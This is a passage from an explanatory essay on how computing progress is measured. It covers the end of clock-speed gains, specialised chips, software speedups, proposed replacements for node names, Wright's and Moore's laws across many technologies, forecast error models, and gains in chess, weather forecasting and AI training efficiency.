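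Chipmakers therefore stopped raising the clock speed. If Apple's trend from 1977 to 2004 had continued, a computer in 2018 would have run at almost 90 gigahertz, but the server Leiserson used for his lecture that year ran at 2.9 gigahertz. The National Academies described the limit as economic, because chips already used so much power that it was doubtful whether a faster clock was worth the cost, and a slower one might make more sense.

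Besides the heat problem, designers were running out of ways to make one processor do several things at once. A modern processor may have 60 instructions in progress, of which about 15 are branches, points where the program can go either of two ways. The processor has to guess which way each branch will go, and it throws away the work that follows a wrong guess. To get all 15 right nine times out of ten, it has to guess each one correctly 99.3 percent of the time (0.993^15 = 0.90), and few programs are that predictable.

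The transistor count stopped standing for speed when Dennard scaling ended. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) dates that to 2004 or 2005, when clock speeds stalled. Judged by power per square millimetre, Dennard scaling faded between about 2007 and 2012. Performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year at its best, enough for a 50-fold gain in ten years, but by only 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013, enough to roughly double in ten years. By 2018 the speed of a single processor was growing by only a few percent a year, a rate at which doubling would take roughly twenty years. Transistor counts stayed close to their old trend throughout, as the M1 Max of 2021 showed.

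### More cores and special chips

Chipmakers used the additional transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Intel's Core i7 3960X of 2011 had six. A chip with twice as many transistors could have twice as many cores and do more computing in total, but a program written as a single sequence of steps used only one core and ran no faster. In Leiserson's words, performance was "no longer free", because programmers now had to adapt their software to get it.

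Adapting the software helps only if the work can be divided among cores. If 1 percent of a program has to run one step at a time, 64 cores make it about 39 times faster (1 / (0.01 + 0.99/64)), not 64 times. The cores are then idle for more than a third of the time on average, and idle cores still use some power.

The alternative is a chip designed for one kind of work. A graphics processor, or GPU, runs at about a third of the clock speed of an ordinary processor, but performs about 100 times as many calculations in each cycle. It can also move five to ten times as much data at once, though the data takes longer to arrive. Thompson and Spanuth explain that such designs suit calculations that split into many parallel parts, follow a regular pattern, need little data from memory and can be done with fewer digits of precision. Deep learning meets all these conditions. Nvidia, which has an interest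 in the result because it makes GPUs, estimated in 2017 that a GPU was at least 35 times as fast as an ordinary processor at a deep-learning task. Google's first TPU, a chip made solely to run neural networks, was 29 times as fast on a weighted average of six tasks from the company's data centres.

If special chips are so much faster, why did so few people use them before? Thompson and Spanuth's answer is that general-purpose processors improved too quickly. Designing and manufacturing a special chip with the latest technology cost about $80 million in 2018, and the buyers have to share that cost. Suppose the special chip is twice as fast as an ordinary one. When ordinary processors improve by 48 percent a year, they catch up in less than two years, but at 8 percent a year they need nine. Thompson and Spanuth's model compares one special chip with a series of ordinary ones costing the same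 in total, and calculates how many special chips a customer would have to order for the investment to pay off:

| Advantage of the special chip | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times faster | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 times faster | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The slowdown matters most for chips with a modest advantage, where the number needed falls by a factor of 12. In the model, both kinds of chip have access to the latest manufacturing process, so the result does not depend on special chips improving faster. The exact numbers depend on the assumed costs, but it is hard to see how the direction could be wrong.

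Thompson and Spanuth conclude that computing is splitting into a fast lane and a slow lane. Large companies with suitable calculations, such as Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba, can pay for their own specialised chips. Others have to stay with general-purpose processors. Databases, for example, do not suit specialised chips, and a scientist with an unusual calculation needs too few chips to justify a new design. Thousands of small users might together need enough, but they would have to organise first. Thompson and Spanuth expect the split to widen, because every customer who leaves for specialised chips reduces the money available to improve general-purpose ones.

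Their evidence for this last step is weaker. People began keeping their computers and phones for longer (American smartphones lasted 23 months on average in 2014 and 31 months in 2018), but perhaps only because the old ones were still good enough. The two lanes are also not fully separate. Cloud companies can build specialized chips and rent them to small users, and deep learning itself moved into the fast lane when researchers adapted their methods to chips that others had designed for graphics.

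However, the unequal gains are enough to make any single figure for progress misleading. If a new machine does deep learning 35 times as fast as the old one and database work at the same speed, a user who spent half of the old machine's time on each gets everything done 1.9 times as fast. The speedup is 8 times for a user who spent 90 percent of the time on deep learning and 1.1 times for one who spent 10 percent, although all three have machines with the same number of transistors. The mix of work made much less difference while general-purpose processors were speeding up most programs at similar rates.

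### From six hours to under a second

The opposite also happens: the hardware stays the same and the computer becomes thousands of times faster at a task. Leiserson's lecture demonstrates this with the multiplication of two matrices, square tables of numbers with 4,096 rows and columns. The textbook method takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications. All versions ran on the same server, which had 18 cores:

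| Version | Running time in seconds | Times faster than the first |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 18 |
| Loops in a different order | 178 | 118 |
| Compiler set to optimise | 55 | 385 |
| All 18 cores | 3.0 | 6,921 |

The first gains come from the choice of programming language. Python interprets each statement as the program runs, while C translates the whole program into machine instructions beforehand. Changing the order of the loops also helps. The worst order takes about 17 times as long as the best, even though the arithmetic is the same. The server stores each matrix row by row and fetches neighbouring numbers from memory in blocks. A loop that moves along a row uses the whole block, but a loop that moves down a column uses only one number before it needs another block.

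Slides by FastCode (2024) extend the same table. Dividing the matrices into pieces that fit into the cache cuts the time to 1.3 seconds, and using instructions that process several numbers at once cuts it to 0.7. The program is then about 30,000 times as fast as the Python version, which is nearly 15 doublings, or about thirty years of Moore's law.

*There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) argues that most future improvements will have to come from software, algorithms and hardware design, now that transistors can hardly get smaller. In the paper's published run of the matrix example, the final version was more than 62,000 times as fast as the Python version. Rewriting the code in C contributed a factor of 47, using many cores about 7, a better memory layout about 20 and special instructions about 9.

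The example makes the approach look better than it usually is. Hardly anyone who needs to multiply large matrices writes the loops in Python, because standard libraries include fast versions, and Leiserson warns that not all code is so easy to divide among cores. The gain is also available only once. At 0.7 seconds, the program reaches 23 percent of the server's theoretical maximum, so it could run at most 4.3 times faster on that machine, while the first version left room for a speedup of more than 100,000 times. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* predicts that the new gains will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic". They will still be worth having, but nobody can schedule them as the chip industry scheduled reductions in line width.

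### Is there a better number?

In *The end of Moore's Law*, an essay in the OECD's collection *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, Henry Kressel of the investment firm Warburg Pincus considers Moore's law a useful metric that has run its course. He reports that the industry expects transistor density to double over the next ten years, rather than the next two. But he denies that progress in computing is ending. In his view, any established line of improvement eventually reaches diminishing returns, and unexpected innovations from elsewhere can then speed up progress again.

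Kressel gives several examples. Manufacturers are stacking memory and logic in layers, which shortens the connections between them. Some new packages put lasers and optical fibre next to the chip, so data travels between chips faster and with less power. Cloud companies let customers rent large amounts of computing power only when they need it. None of these appears in a count of transistors per unit of area on a flat chip. Chips also make up a shrinking share of a system's total cost, mainly because software's share is growing.

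Kressel thinks no reliable general metric exists to replace the transistor count, because computing systems differ too much in type, scale and function, and their performance changes in many respects at once. He thinks people are more likely to develop metrics for specific systems, such as smartphones or cloud services.

That is plausible, as the matrix example shows. For a fixed task, running time in seconds is a good measure, and "twice as fast" means something definite. The difficulty is in combining the times for different tasks. But Kressel's position also makes his own optimism harder to support. Without a general metric, he can show that innovation continues in many places, but not that it adds up to as much progress as before. Thompson and Spanuth's figures for general-purpose processors suggest that many users are seeing less progress than before.

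Engineers have tried to find a replacement anyway, partly because the existing measure had become meaningless. The industry used to name each generation of chips after the length of the transistor's gate, which was about half the spacing between neighbouring wires. Samuel K. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* (IEEE Spectrum, 2020) describes how the names stopped matching these dimensions, starting in the mid-1990s. The 130-nanometre generation had 70-nanometre gates. Intel's 22-nanometre generation of 2011 had 26-nanometre gates, half-spacings of 40 nanometres, and current-carrying fins 8 nanometres wide.

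Paolo Gargini, who had led the industry's international roadmap, proposed a label made of three measurements: the distance between gates, the distance between wires and the number of layers of transistors. The 5-nanometre generation would be labelled G48M36T1, for 48 nanometres between gates, 36 nanometres between wires and one layer. Multiplying the two distances gives the smallest possible area of a transistor, 1,728 square nanometres, which would allow 580 million transistors per square millimetre. The densest memory block reported for that generation had 286 million, about half as many. Gargini expected the two distances to stop shrinking around 2029, after which only the number of layers could grow.

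IEEE Spectrum's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology* reports that a group from Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and TSMC proposed a metric, LMC, to describe more of the computer. LMC gives the number of logic transistors, main memory cells, and connections between the two per square millimetre. The best technology available in 2020 had 38 million transistors, 383 million memory cells and 12,000 connections per square millimetre. The group insisted on numbers that go up and have no natural end, partly to help recruitment, because its members feared that node names counting down to 1 nanometre made the field look finished to students.

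Including the connections makes sense, because a processor that is waiting for data gains nothing from more transistors. Friedman and Hanbicki object to Moore's law partly for this reason, and list several such bottlenecks that transistor density does not capture. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, the number of operations that hardware can perform per second rose 90,000-fold in twenty years, while the rate at which main memory can supply data rose only 30-fold.

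In the historical data that LMC's designers published, all three densities grew together, in everything from phones to supercomputers. If that pattern were reliable, one number would still be enough, because any of the three could stand for the other two, just as the transistor count once stood for speed. But Samuel Moore points out that the density of connections has grown in jumps, whenever a new way of packaging chips came along. When the three diverge, LMC cannot always show which of two systems is more advanced. If one has twice the logic density and the other twice the density of connections, the answer depends on the work they have to do.

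Even the values are uncertain. Samuel Moore's article, also from 2020, gives the best combination as [260M, 200M, 12K], with nearly seven times the logic density given in the earlier report and about half the memory density. Part of the discrepancy may arise because the metric's designers chose not to specify how to measure logic density, which varies a great deal across a chip. Brian Cline of the chip designer Arm told Samuel Moore that no single measure of logic density suits all hardware, and that Arm had given up looking for one.

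Other companies wanted something else. The memory maker Micron still considered cost per bit the most important measure. GlobalFoundries, which had stopped competing to make the smallest transistors in 2018, saw little need for a new metric, since only a few companies were still competing. Michael Mayberry, then Intel's chief technology officer, thought an imperfect metric that everyone accepted would be better than the node names, but he doubted that one number could capture how good a generation of chips was. Customers also want to know how a chip performs, which density does not measure. The running time of Leiserson's matrix program fell from six hours to three seconds without any change in the three LMC densities.

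## Do other technologies follow laws of the same kind?

Many technologies have become cheaper at a roughly exponential rate, although few have done so as fast as the transistor. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered yearly cost records for 66 technologies and estimated an average rate for each. Here are some of their estimates, converted into halving times:

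| Technology | Average change in cost per year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | −44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | −39% | 17 months |
| Solar modules | −10% | 7 years |
| Polystyrene | −6% | 12 years |
| Milk (US) | −2% | 35 years |

Some technologies did not get cheaper. The price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no clear trend. Electricity from new American nuclear plants became two to three times as expensive. Nuclear plants and solar modules both date from the 1950s, yet the price of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

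### Cost against time and cost against production

Moore's law, restated for costs, is an exponential fall over time:

c(t) = c₀ × e^(−rt),

where c₀ is the cost at the start and r the rate of decline. The cost halves every 0.69/r years.

The older formula has no time in it. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright related the cost of an airplane to the number already built. Wright's law is

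c(y) = c₁ × y^(−α),

where y is cumulative production (all the units ever made), c₁ the cost of the first unit, and α a constant. Each doubling of y multiplies the cost by 2^(−α), which is called the progress ratio. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give 0.8 as a typical value, with α about 0.32. The 200th unit then costs 80 percent as much as the 100th, and the 400th costs 64 percent.

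Wright's explanation was that workers gain experience and get better tools. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, point out that he considered only how a fixed design becomes cheaper to manufacture. Later researchers applied his formula to whole industries, including some, like chipmaking, in which the design changed completely.

The two formulas look like rival explanations, but they coincide if production grows exponentially, as the technology scholar Devendra Sahal noticed. Suppose y = y₀ × e^(gt). Then t = ln(y/y₀)/g, and putting this into Moore's form gives

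c = c₀ × e^(−r × ln(y/y₀)/g) = c₀ × (y/y₀)^(−r/g).

This is Wright's law with α = r/g. Spencer and Seidel estimated that the cost of a chip component fell by 30 percent a year, so r = 0.36, while the number sold grew by about 64 percent a year, so g = 0.50. That makes α about 0.72 and the progress ratio 61 percent. The same data support saying that components got 30 percent cheaper every year and that they got 39 percent cheaper with every doubling of cumulative production.

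The formulas give different forecasts once production stops growing. For example, a product's cumulative production might have been doubling every three years, with each doubling cutting the cost by 20 percent. If yearly production then stays flat, the next three doublings take 4.3, 8.7 and 17 years. Under Wright's law the cost falls more and more slowly, but under Moore's it still falls by 20 percent every three years. The difference matters to a government that wants cheaper solar panels, because subsidising production makes the cost fall faster only under Wright's law.

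### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas by hindcasting. They fitted each formula to the data up to some past year, forecast the years after it and checked the forecasts against what happened. Their data covered 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years. The formulas included Moore's, Wright's, one by Goddard in which cost depends on yearly production (economies of scale), and several combinations.

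Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. A formula by the economist William Nordhaus that combines the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. The formula includes both time and production, which rise together, so many versions of it fit the past data, and most of those forecast poorly.

The two laws nearly tied because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every record, and the measured α was close to r/g, as Sahal's argument predicts. Lafond and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found that when one law overestimates progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount. Wright's law did slightly better at the longest horizons, but there were few forecasts at those horizons. The records therefore support the shape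 of the curve much better than they support any explanation of what drives it.

Nagy and colleagues also found that forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. They concluded that computers improve unusually fast but follow the same pattern as other technologies. This conclusion applies to the cost of one unit, the only measure they used. They also wrote that no single number can describe how well a technology performs, and that a transistor in a modern chip may behave quite differently from the separate transistors of the past.

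### How wrong should a forecast expect to be?

A straight line through the logarithms of past costs gives a forecast but no honest measure of its error. It treats every departure from the line as temporary, so that an unusually high price this year implies a sharp fall next year. Farmer and Lafond assume instead that shocks last. If a shortage of materials raises the price, the next forecast starts from the higher price. Their model is a random walk with drift:

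y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t),

where y is the logarithm of the cost, μ the average yearly change (the drift) and n(t) a random shock with standard deviation K.

To forecast τ years ahead, one takes the latest value and adds μ × τ. The forecast can be wrong for two reasons. First, τ new shocks arrive, each with variance K², which adds K² × τ. Second, the drift is only an estimate. Based on m past yearly changes, it has variance K²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies this variance by τ². The expected squared error is therefore

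K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The second term soon dominates when the record is short. Moore had five yearly steps behind his 1965 forecast and looked ten years ahead. With m = 5 and τ = 10 the bracket is 10 + 20, so two-thirds of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the slope. With 33 years of data the bracket would be 10 + 3. (Moore forecast a count and the model was built for costs, so the comparison is a loose one.)

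Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. The likely reason is that shocks are correlated from one year to the next, so a good year tends to follow another good year. To account for this, they added a parameter θ and set it to 0.63, the value that best reproduced the observed errors. Estimates from the individual technologies' records average only about 0.25, so the wider forecast band is calibrated to past forecast errors rather than derived from first principles. Still, a single value of θ matched the errors at nearly all twenty horizons, which was not guaranteed.

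Their forecast for solar modules, for example, starts from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt. Over 33 yearly changes, the drift was −0.10 and K was 0.15. 2030 is 17 years after 2013, so τ is 17.

1. The central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15.
2. Without runs of good and bad years, the variance is 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33) = 0.58.
3. With θ = 0.63, the variance is about 1.8 times larger, or 1.07, which is a standard deviation of 1.03.
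4. One standard deviation on a logarithmic scale is a factor of e^1.03, or 2.8. The price should therefore land between $0.05 and $0.42 about two times in three.
5. Two standard deviations are a factor of 7.9, so the 95 percent range is $0.02 to $1.18.
6. The 2013 price is 1.65 standard deviations above the central forecast, so the chance that modules cost more in 2030 than in 2013 is about 5 percent.

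Solar power had one of the best records in the data, but the top of the 95 percent range for its forecast price is about 60 times the bottom. Much of this width comes from a few years after 2000 when prices departed sharply from the trend. The forecast is very informative about the direction of the price but much less so about the price itself.

Technologies that improve faster also tend to improve less regularly. On average, the size of the shocks, K, is about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. For transistors, this formula predicts a K of 0.40, but the actual figure is 0.24. The chip industry's shared roadmaps may have helped to keep transistors on schedule, although K for memory chips, which the same roadmaps covered, is almost exactly what the formula predicts.

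### Why some designs improve faster than others

Neither formula explains why DNA sequencing and polystyrene have such different rates. McNerney and colleagues suggest that one reason may be how strongly the parts of a design depend on one another. Their model technology has n components, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Changing one component affects d components, itself included. An engineer picks a component at random, draws new random costs for the d components it affects, and keeps the change only if their total cost falls.

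With d = 1, a component that costs 0.1 improves in one attempt out of ten, because a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.1 that often. A successful attempt halves the cost on average, which makes the next success half as likely. Each halving therefore takes about twice as many attempts as the last, and the cost falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts.

Dependence makes success much rarer. If three linked components cost 0.1 each, the three new costs have to add up to less than 0.3. The probability is 0.3³/(3 × 2 × 1) = 0.0045, or one attempt in 222. In general, the cost falls as a power of the number of attempts, with exponent

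α = 1/(γ × d),

where γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single component. If γ is 1, then:

| Components affected by each change (d) | α | Cost after each doubling of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 79% |
| 6 | 0.17 | 89% |

The middle row is close to the typical progress ratio of 80 percent. The number of components n affects how long the power law takes to set in, but not the exponent. A design with many parts can therefore improve quickly as long as each part affects few others.

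Real designs are less uniform. For example, McNerney and colleagues show the dependencies between 13 components of a car's brake system. A component can get cheaper when engineers work on it directly or on another component that affects it, and the easier of these routes determines how fast its cost falls. The component whose cost falls most slowly eventually makes up most of the total. If there is only one such bottleneck, the total cost barely moves for long periods and then drops suddenly, but if there are several similar ones, their drops average out and progress looks smooth.

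In the model, cost falls as a power of the number of attempts, which amounts to Wright's law if each unit produced brings one attempt. For the cost to halve at regular intervals, the number of attempts has to grow exponentially. That fits Bloom and colleagues' finding that research effort in the chip industry rose several-fold while the rate of doubling stayed the same. But the engineers in the model try changes without knowing which will help, whereas the people who shrank transistors knew in advance that smaller ones would be better. The value of d also depends on who draws the diagram, since a car's "electrical system" can count as one component or as hundreds.

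### Measuring what a technology does

All these records follow one product. But lead-acid batteries gave way to lithium ones, and someone who wants to store electricity does not mind which kind does it. Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, therefore classified technologies by an operation and by what the operation is performed on:

| Operation | Matter | Energy | Information |
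|---|---|---|---|
| Transform | Blast furnace | Engine, electric motor | Calculator |
| Transport | Truck | Electrical grid | Telephone, Internet |
| Store | Warehouse | Battery, flywheel | Book, magnetic disk |

Their full table adds two more operations, exchange and control. They measured each function as a desired output divided by something scarce, such as watt-hours stored per kilogram, per litre or per dollar. Where they could, they collected data covering more than a hundred years.

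Progress in both energy and information looked exponential over these long periods, with no clear levelling off and no jumps when one technology replaced another. Functions involving information improved by 19 to 37 percent a year, doubling every two to four years. Functions involving energy improved by only 3 to 13 percent a year, doubling every six to 23 years. Koh and Magee's explanation, which resembles McNerney's model, is that losses and limits on efficiency constrain energy devices, while information devices divide naturally into modules that engineers can improve independently.

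This comes closer to measuring functionality than a count of components does, because the measure can stay the same while the device changes. But each function still has several measures, which can rank devices differently. In Koh and Magee's data, lithium batteries were far ahead of lead-acid ones by weight, but no other battery had beaten lead-acid on cost, and nothing in the trend suggested that one soon would. The functions are also very basic. A disk that stores a thousand times as many characters per dollar counts as a thousandfold improvement in storing information, even if the characters are random, and the table includes no function such as translating a novel.

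Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) later tried to cover nearly all technologies in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*. They sorted American patents into 1,757 domains, each a group of inventions that perform the same function using the same scientific knowledge. The estimated improvement rates average 19 percent a year and range from 1.9 to 228.8 percent. About 83 percent of the domains improve by less than 25 percent a year, so their performance takes more than three years to double, and only 201 domains, or 11 percent, improve faster than chips.

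MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* gives a slightly different range for a later version, 2 to 216 percent a year. The slowest domain is the mechanical treatment of skin to remove hair and wrinkles, with a doubling time of 35 years. The fastest is a group of systems for exchanging information, with a doubling time of about seven months. The number of patents in a domain was a poor predictor of its rate of improvement.

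The rates for the 1,757 technologies are predictions. The researchers had measured rates for only 30 technologies, whose patents make up less than 15 percent of the total. They used these to estimate how a technology's rate of improvement relates to the position of its patents in the citation network, then applied that relation to the rest. The method is probably good enough to show that most technologies improve much more slowly than chips. It is weaker for the domains with the highest predicted rates because most of them consist of software and algorithms, and Singh told MIT News that people have rarely if ever made long-term measurements of software performance. The researchers also have a commercial interest in the method, since they founded a company to develop it.

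### A century of cheaper calculation

Kurzweil makes the boldest claim for a broad law. Denning and Lewis cite a graph from his series showing how many calculations per second a fixed, inflation-adjusted sum could buy. The series includes machines with gears and vacuum tubes as well as chips. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (Berleant, 2021) cites investor Steve Jurvetson's version of this idea, titled "120 years of Moore's law", which applies Moore's name to machines built decades before the first chip.

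If all these machines really follow one trend, progress in computing does not depend on shrinking transistors, and the end of one technology is no reason to expect the trend to end. Koh and Magee's results make this more believable, since the battery trend also continued when the leading technology changed.

But over such long periods the doubling time does not seem to be constant. Farmer and Lafond cite long-run studies of computers by Nordhaus and by Nagy and colleagues that found faster than exponential growth, meaning that the doubling time got shorter. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. Suppose the doubling time is four years for the first 50 years and two years for the next 50. The first period has 12.5 doublings and the second has 25, so a forecast that extended the first trend would be too low by a factor of almost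 6,000 by the end of the second period.

Kurzweil could put a mechanical calculator and a microchip on one graph because both can add, and an addition is the same on either machine. The unit is stable because it leaves out nearly everything else that changed. For instance, a mechanical calculator could not store a program, but the price of an addition does not measure memory or software. The matrix program in Leiserson's lecture did the same arithmetic whether it took six hours or three seconds.

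Counting calculations per dollar also gives every calculation the same weight. When calculations were expensive, people paid only for the ones they needed most, such as those for a census or an artillery firing table. Now a phone performs billions to sharpen a photograph. A thousand times as many calculations per dollar is a real gain, but it would be worth a thousand times as much only if the last calculation were as useful as the first, and price data can't show whether it is.

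### Which technologies leave long records?

Nagy and colleagues quote Bill Gates as saying, "Exponential improvement – that is rare", and reply that it is common. Their data may make it look more common than it is. They used whatever records they could find that covered at least ten years without a gap and kept the same unit. A product that companies gave up after three years cannot have a ten-year record, and few people keep careful price records of a technology that is making little progress.

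Farmer and Lafond selected more strictly. Of their 66 technologies, they dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, crude oil and cane sugar. This is reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but they judged improvement on the whole record, including the years used to test the model's forecasts. Someone forecasting partway through the record would not have known which technologies to leave out.

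The 53 that remained are also less varied than one might expect, since the data set classes 39 of them as chemicals, a group that includes metals such as aluminium. Most of the chemical records come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, a year before the first oil crisis raised the price of the industry's main raw material. Farmer and Lafond repeated the test with random halves of the data and got similar results, so the findings don't depend on any single technology. But this check can't rule out a bias towards successful technologies in the whole collection, because the random halves would share it. They mention separately that the prices of more than a hundred minerals changed by less than a factor of ten over a century.

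Chemical prices are much easier to compare over time, because a tonne of styrene in 1970 was the same product as a tonne in 1955. The data also include television sets, which Farmer and Lafond admit improved so much that the price of "one television" means little. They wanted to correct for such changes, but it would have taken too much work, and dropping every doubtful case would have left little data. The regularity is therefore best established for products that, unlike computers, hardly changed.

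## Does more computing power bring steady gains in what computers do?

Results in several fields improved fairly steadily as computing power grew, but each gain of the same size took several times as much computing as the one before. Better algorithms reduced the computing needed for many of the same results, though much less regularly than chips improved.

Moore's law and the falling price of a calculation both concern inputs. A weather service can use them to estimate how many operations it can afford, but not how accurate its forecasts will be. A law about results would also have to describe how results change with computing power. If ten times the computing power always cut the forecast error by the same amount, and computing power kept doubling every two years, the service could expect that improvement about every seven years.

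### Five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, looked for this link in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. They collected records of how well each field's computers did and how much computing power they used, then fitted a straight line to the result against the logarithm of computing power:

| Field | Result measured | Gain from 10 times the computing | Variation explained | Data points |
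|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | Average temperature error | 0.33°F less | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | Match with the real shape, 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Exploratory wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

An Elo rating measures a player's strength, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected result of a game. The chess ratings come from matches against people until 2006 and from matches between computers after that, when people could no longer compete. The weather data are the errors in the US weather agency's forecasts of daily high and low temperatures.

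The fitted line has the form

result = a + b × log₁₀(computing power),

so when computing power grows exponentially, the result improves by the same amount every year. In chess, computing power grew by 38 percent a year, or tenfold about every seven years. The line therefore predicts 34 Elo points a year, and the actual average was 38. The weather data fit about as well. The three-day error fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, and growth in computing power accounts for about 2.7 of those 2.8 degrees.

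Equal steps in chess and weather forecasting needed so much more computing because each step multiplied the work. If a chess player has ten options at each turn, a program looking four moves ahead has 10,000 positions to consider, and each extra move multiplies that number by ten, reaching a million at six moves. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving each box's length, width and height takes eight times the computation. Many forecasters also run the model dozens of times with slightly different starting conditions, because small errors at the start can grow into large ones.

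The percentages in the table do not isolate the effect of computing power. Algorithms improved over the same decades, so a line fitted to computing power also picks up their effect. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this when they credit computing together with the algorithmic changes needed to use it. They also cite an estimate that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 processor would have played as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whom IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue first beat a few years later. This suggests that algorithms contributed more than the remaining 12 percent.

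Their best evidence that computing power causes the gains comes from engineers' direct tests. The weather agency, for instance, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and check whether the forecast improves. These tests show that computing helps, but not how much of the past improvement it produced.

There is much less evidence for the last two fields. Of about 200 papers from protein-folding competitions, only five included enough information to estimate the computing power used. For oil, the data from three of the four companies were too sparse or too erratic to use. BP's data suggest that wells became 14 percentage points less likely to succeed each year as easy sites ran out, while each tenfold increase in computing power added 43 points. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which would add 228 points, against 294 lost to harder drilling. A success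 rate cannot change by more than 100 points, so neither figure can be right over the whole period. Both trends occurred at the same time, so the data can hardly separate their effects.

Whether progress counts as linear also depends on the scale. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so a gain of 242 points multiplies the odds against a fixed opponent by about four. Chess programs therefore improved exponentially when measured in odds. The temperature error, however, cannot fall below zero. If it kept falling by a third of a degree with each tenfold increase in computing power, it would reach zero after nine more such increases, so the decline has to slow before then.

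### Better algorithms

The matrix program owed much of its speed to tuning for one server, but a better algorithm, or procedure for solving a problem, needs fewer steps on any machine. Sorting a list of n items by comparing every item with every other takes about n² steps, while a good sorting method takes about n × log₂ n. The second method takes about 100 times fewer steps for 1,000 items and 50,000 times fewer for a million.

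Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one problem exactly. They compared the reduction in steps with the improvement of processors on the SPEC benchmarks:

| Size of the problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
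| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large problems. In some cases the first algorithm was already the best possible. At the other extreme, 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, mostly because someone found a way to avoid exponential growth in the number of steps as the problem gets larger, which faster hardware could never have offset.

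But a yearly average is a misleading measure of this kind of progress. Hardware improved fairly smoothly, whereas a family of algorithms typically went years without improving and then improved sharply. For example, two 1971 papers cut the steps needed to arrange n items in an optimal search tree from exponential to roughly n³ and then to n log n, and nobody has since found an exact method with a better growth rate. The average spreads those two gains over decades.

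Counting steps can also exaggerate progress if the new method has a large fixed overhead. The fastest known methods for multiplying matrices are impractical for this reason. Sherry and Thompson were able to reconstruct the full number of steps for nearly two-thirds of the algorithm families, and found that such overheads were rare among them. A more important limit is that they studied only exact algorithms. AI systems mostly give approximate answers, so their progress needs a different measure.

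### The same result with less training

Researchers can measure how much computation it takes to train a neural network to a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that started the wave of interest in deep learning in 2012. AlexNet's first five guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of the images in the standard ImageNet collection. By 2019 a newer network could reach the same accuracy with 44 times less computation than AlexNet, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much computation per pass.

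The computation needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law would have brought an estimated 11-fold gain over the same period. The factor of 44 is sensitive to small choices, though. Stopping AlexNet's training after 62 of its 90 passes, when it was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy, would have reduced the factor to 30. Other tasks improved at different rates. In translation, the computation needed to reach one fixed level of performance fell 61-fold in three years.

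Measuring progress against a fixed target also leaves out the most important step, which is reaching the target for the first time. No system had reached AlexNet's accuracy before AlexNet, so the measurement starts only after that breakthrough. Hernandez and Brown therefore thought an AI equivalent of Moore's law would be harder to measure, because "it's about progress on the frontier of optimization problems", not on any single problem. The problems on the frontier keep changing, and people tend to invest in those where they are already making progress. Hernandez and Brown considered such a law possible but did not claim to have found one.

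### Two to six times a year

More recent estimates, for language models, differ widely. In 2024, Anson Ho and others estimated that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They put the rate at 2.83 times a year, although 22,000-fold over eleven years is closer to 2.5. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain the 22,000-fold estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

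Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more computation it took to reach the same result. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but because the improvements overlapped, a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older design.

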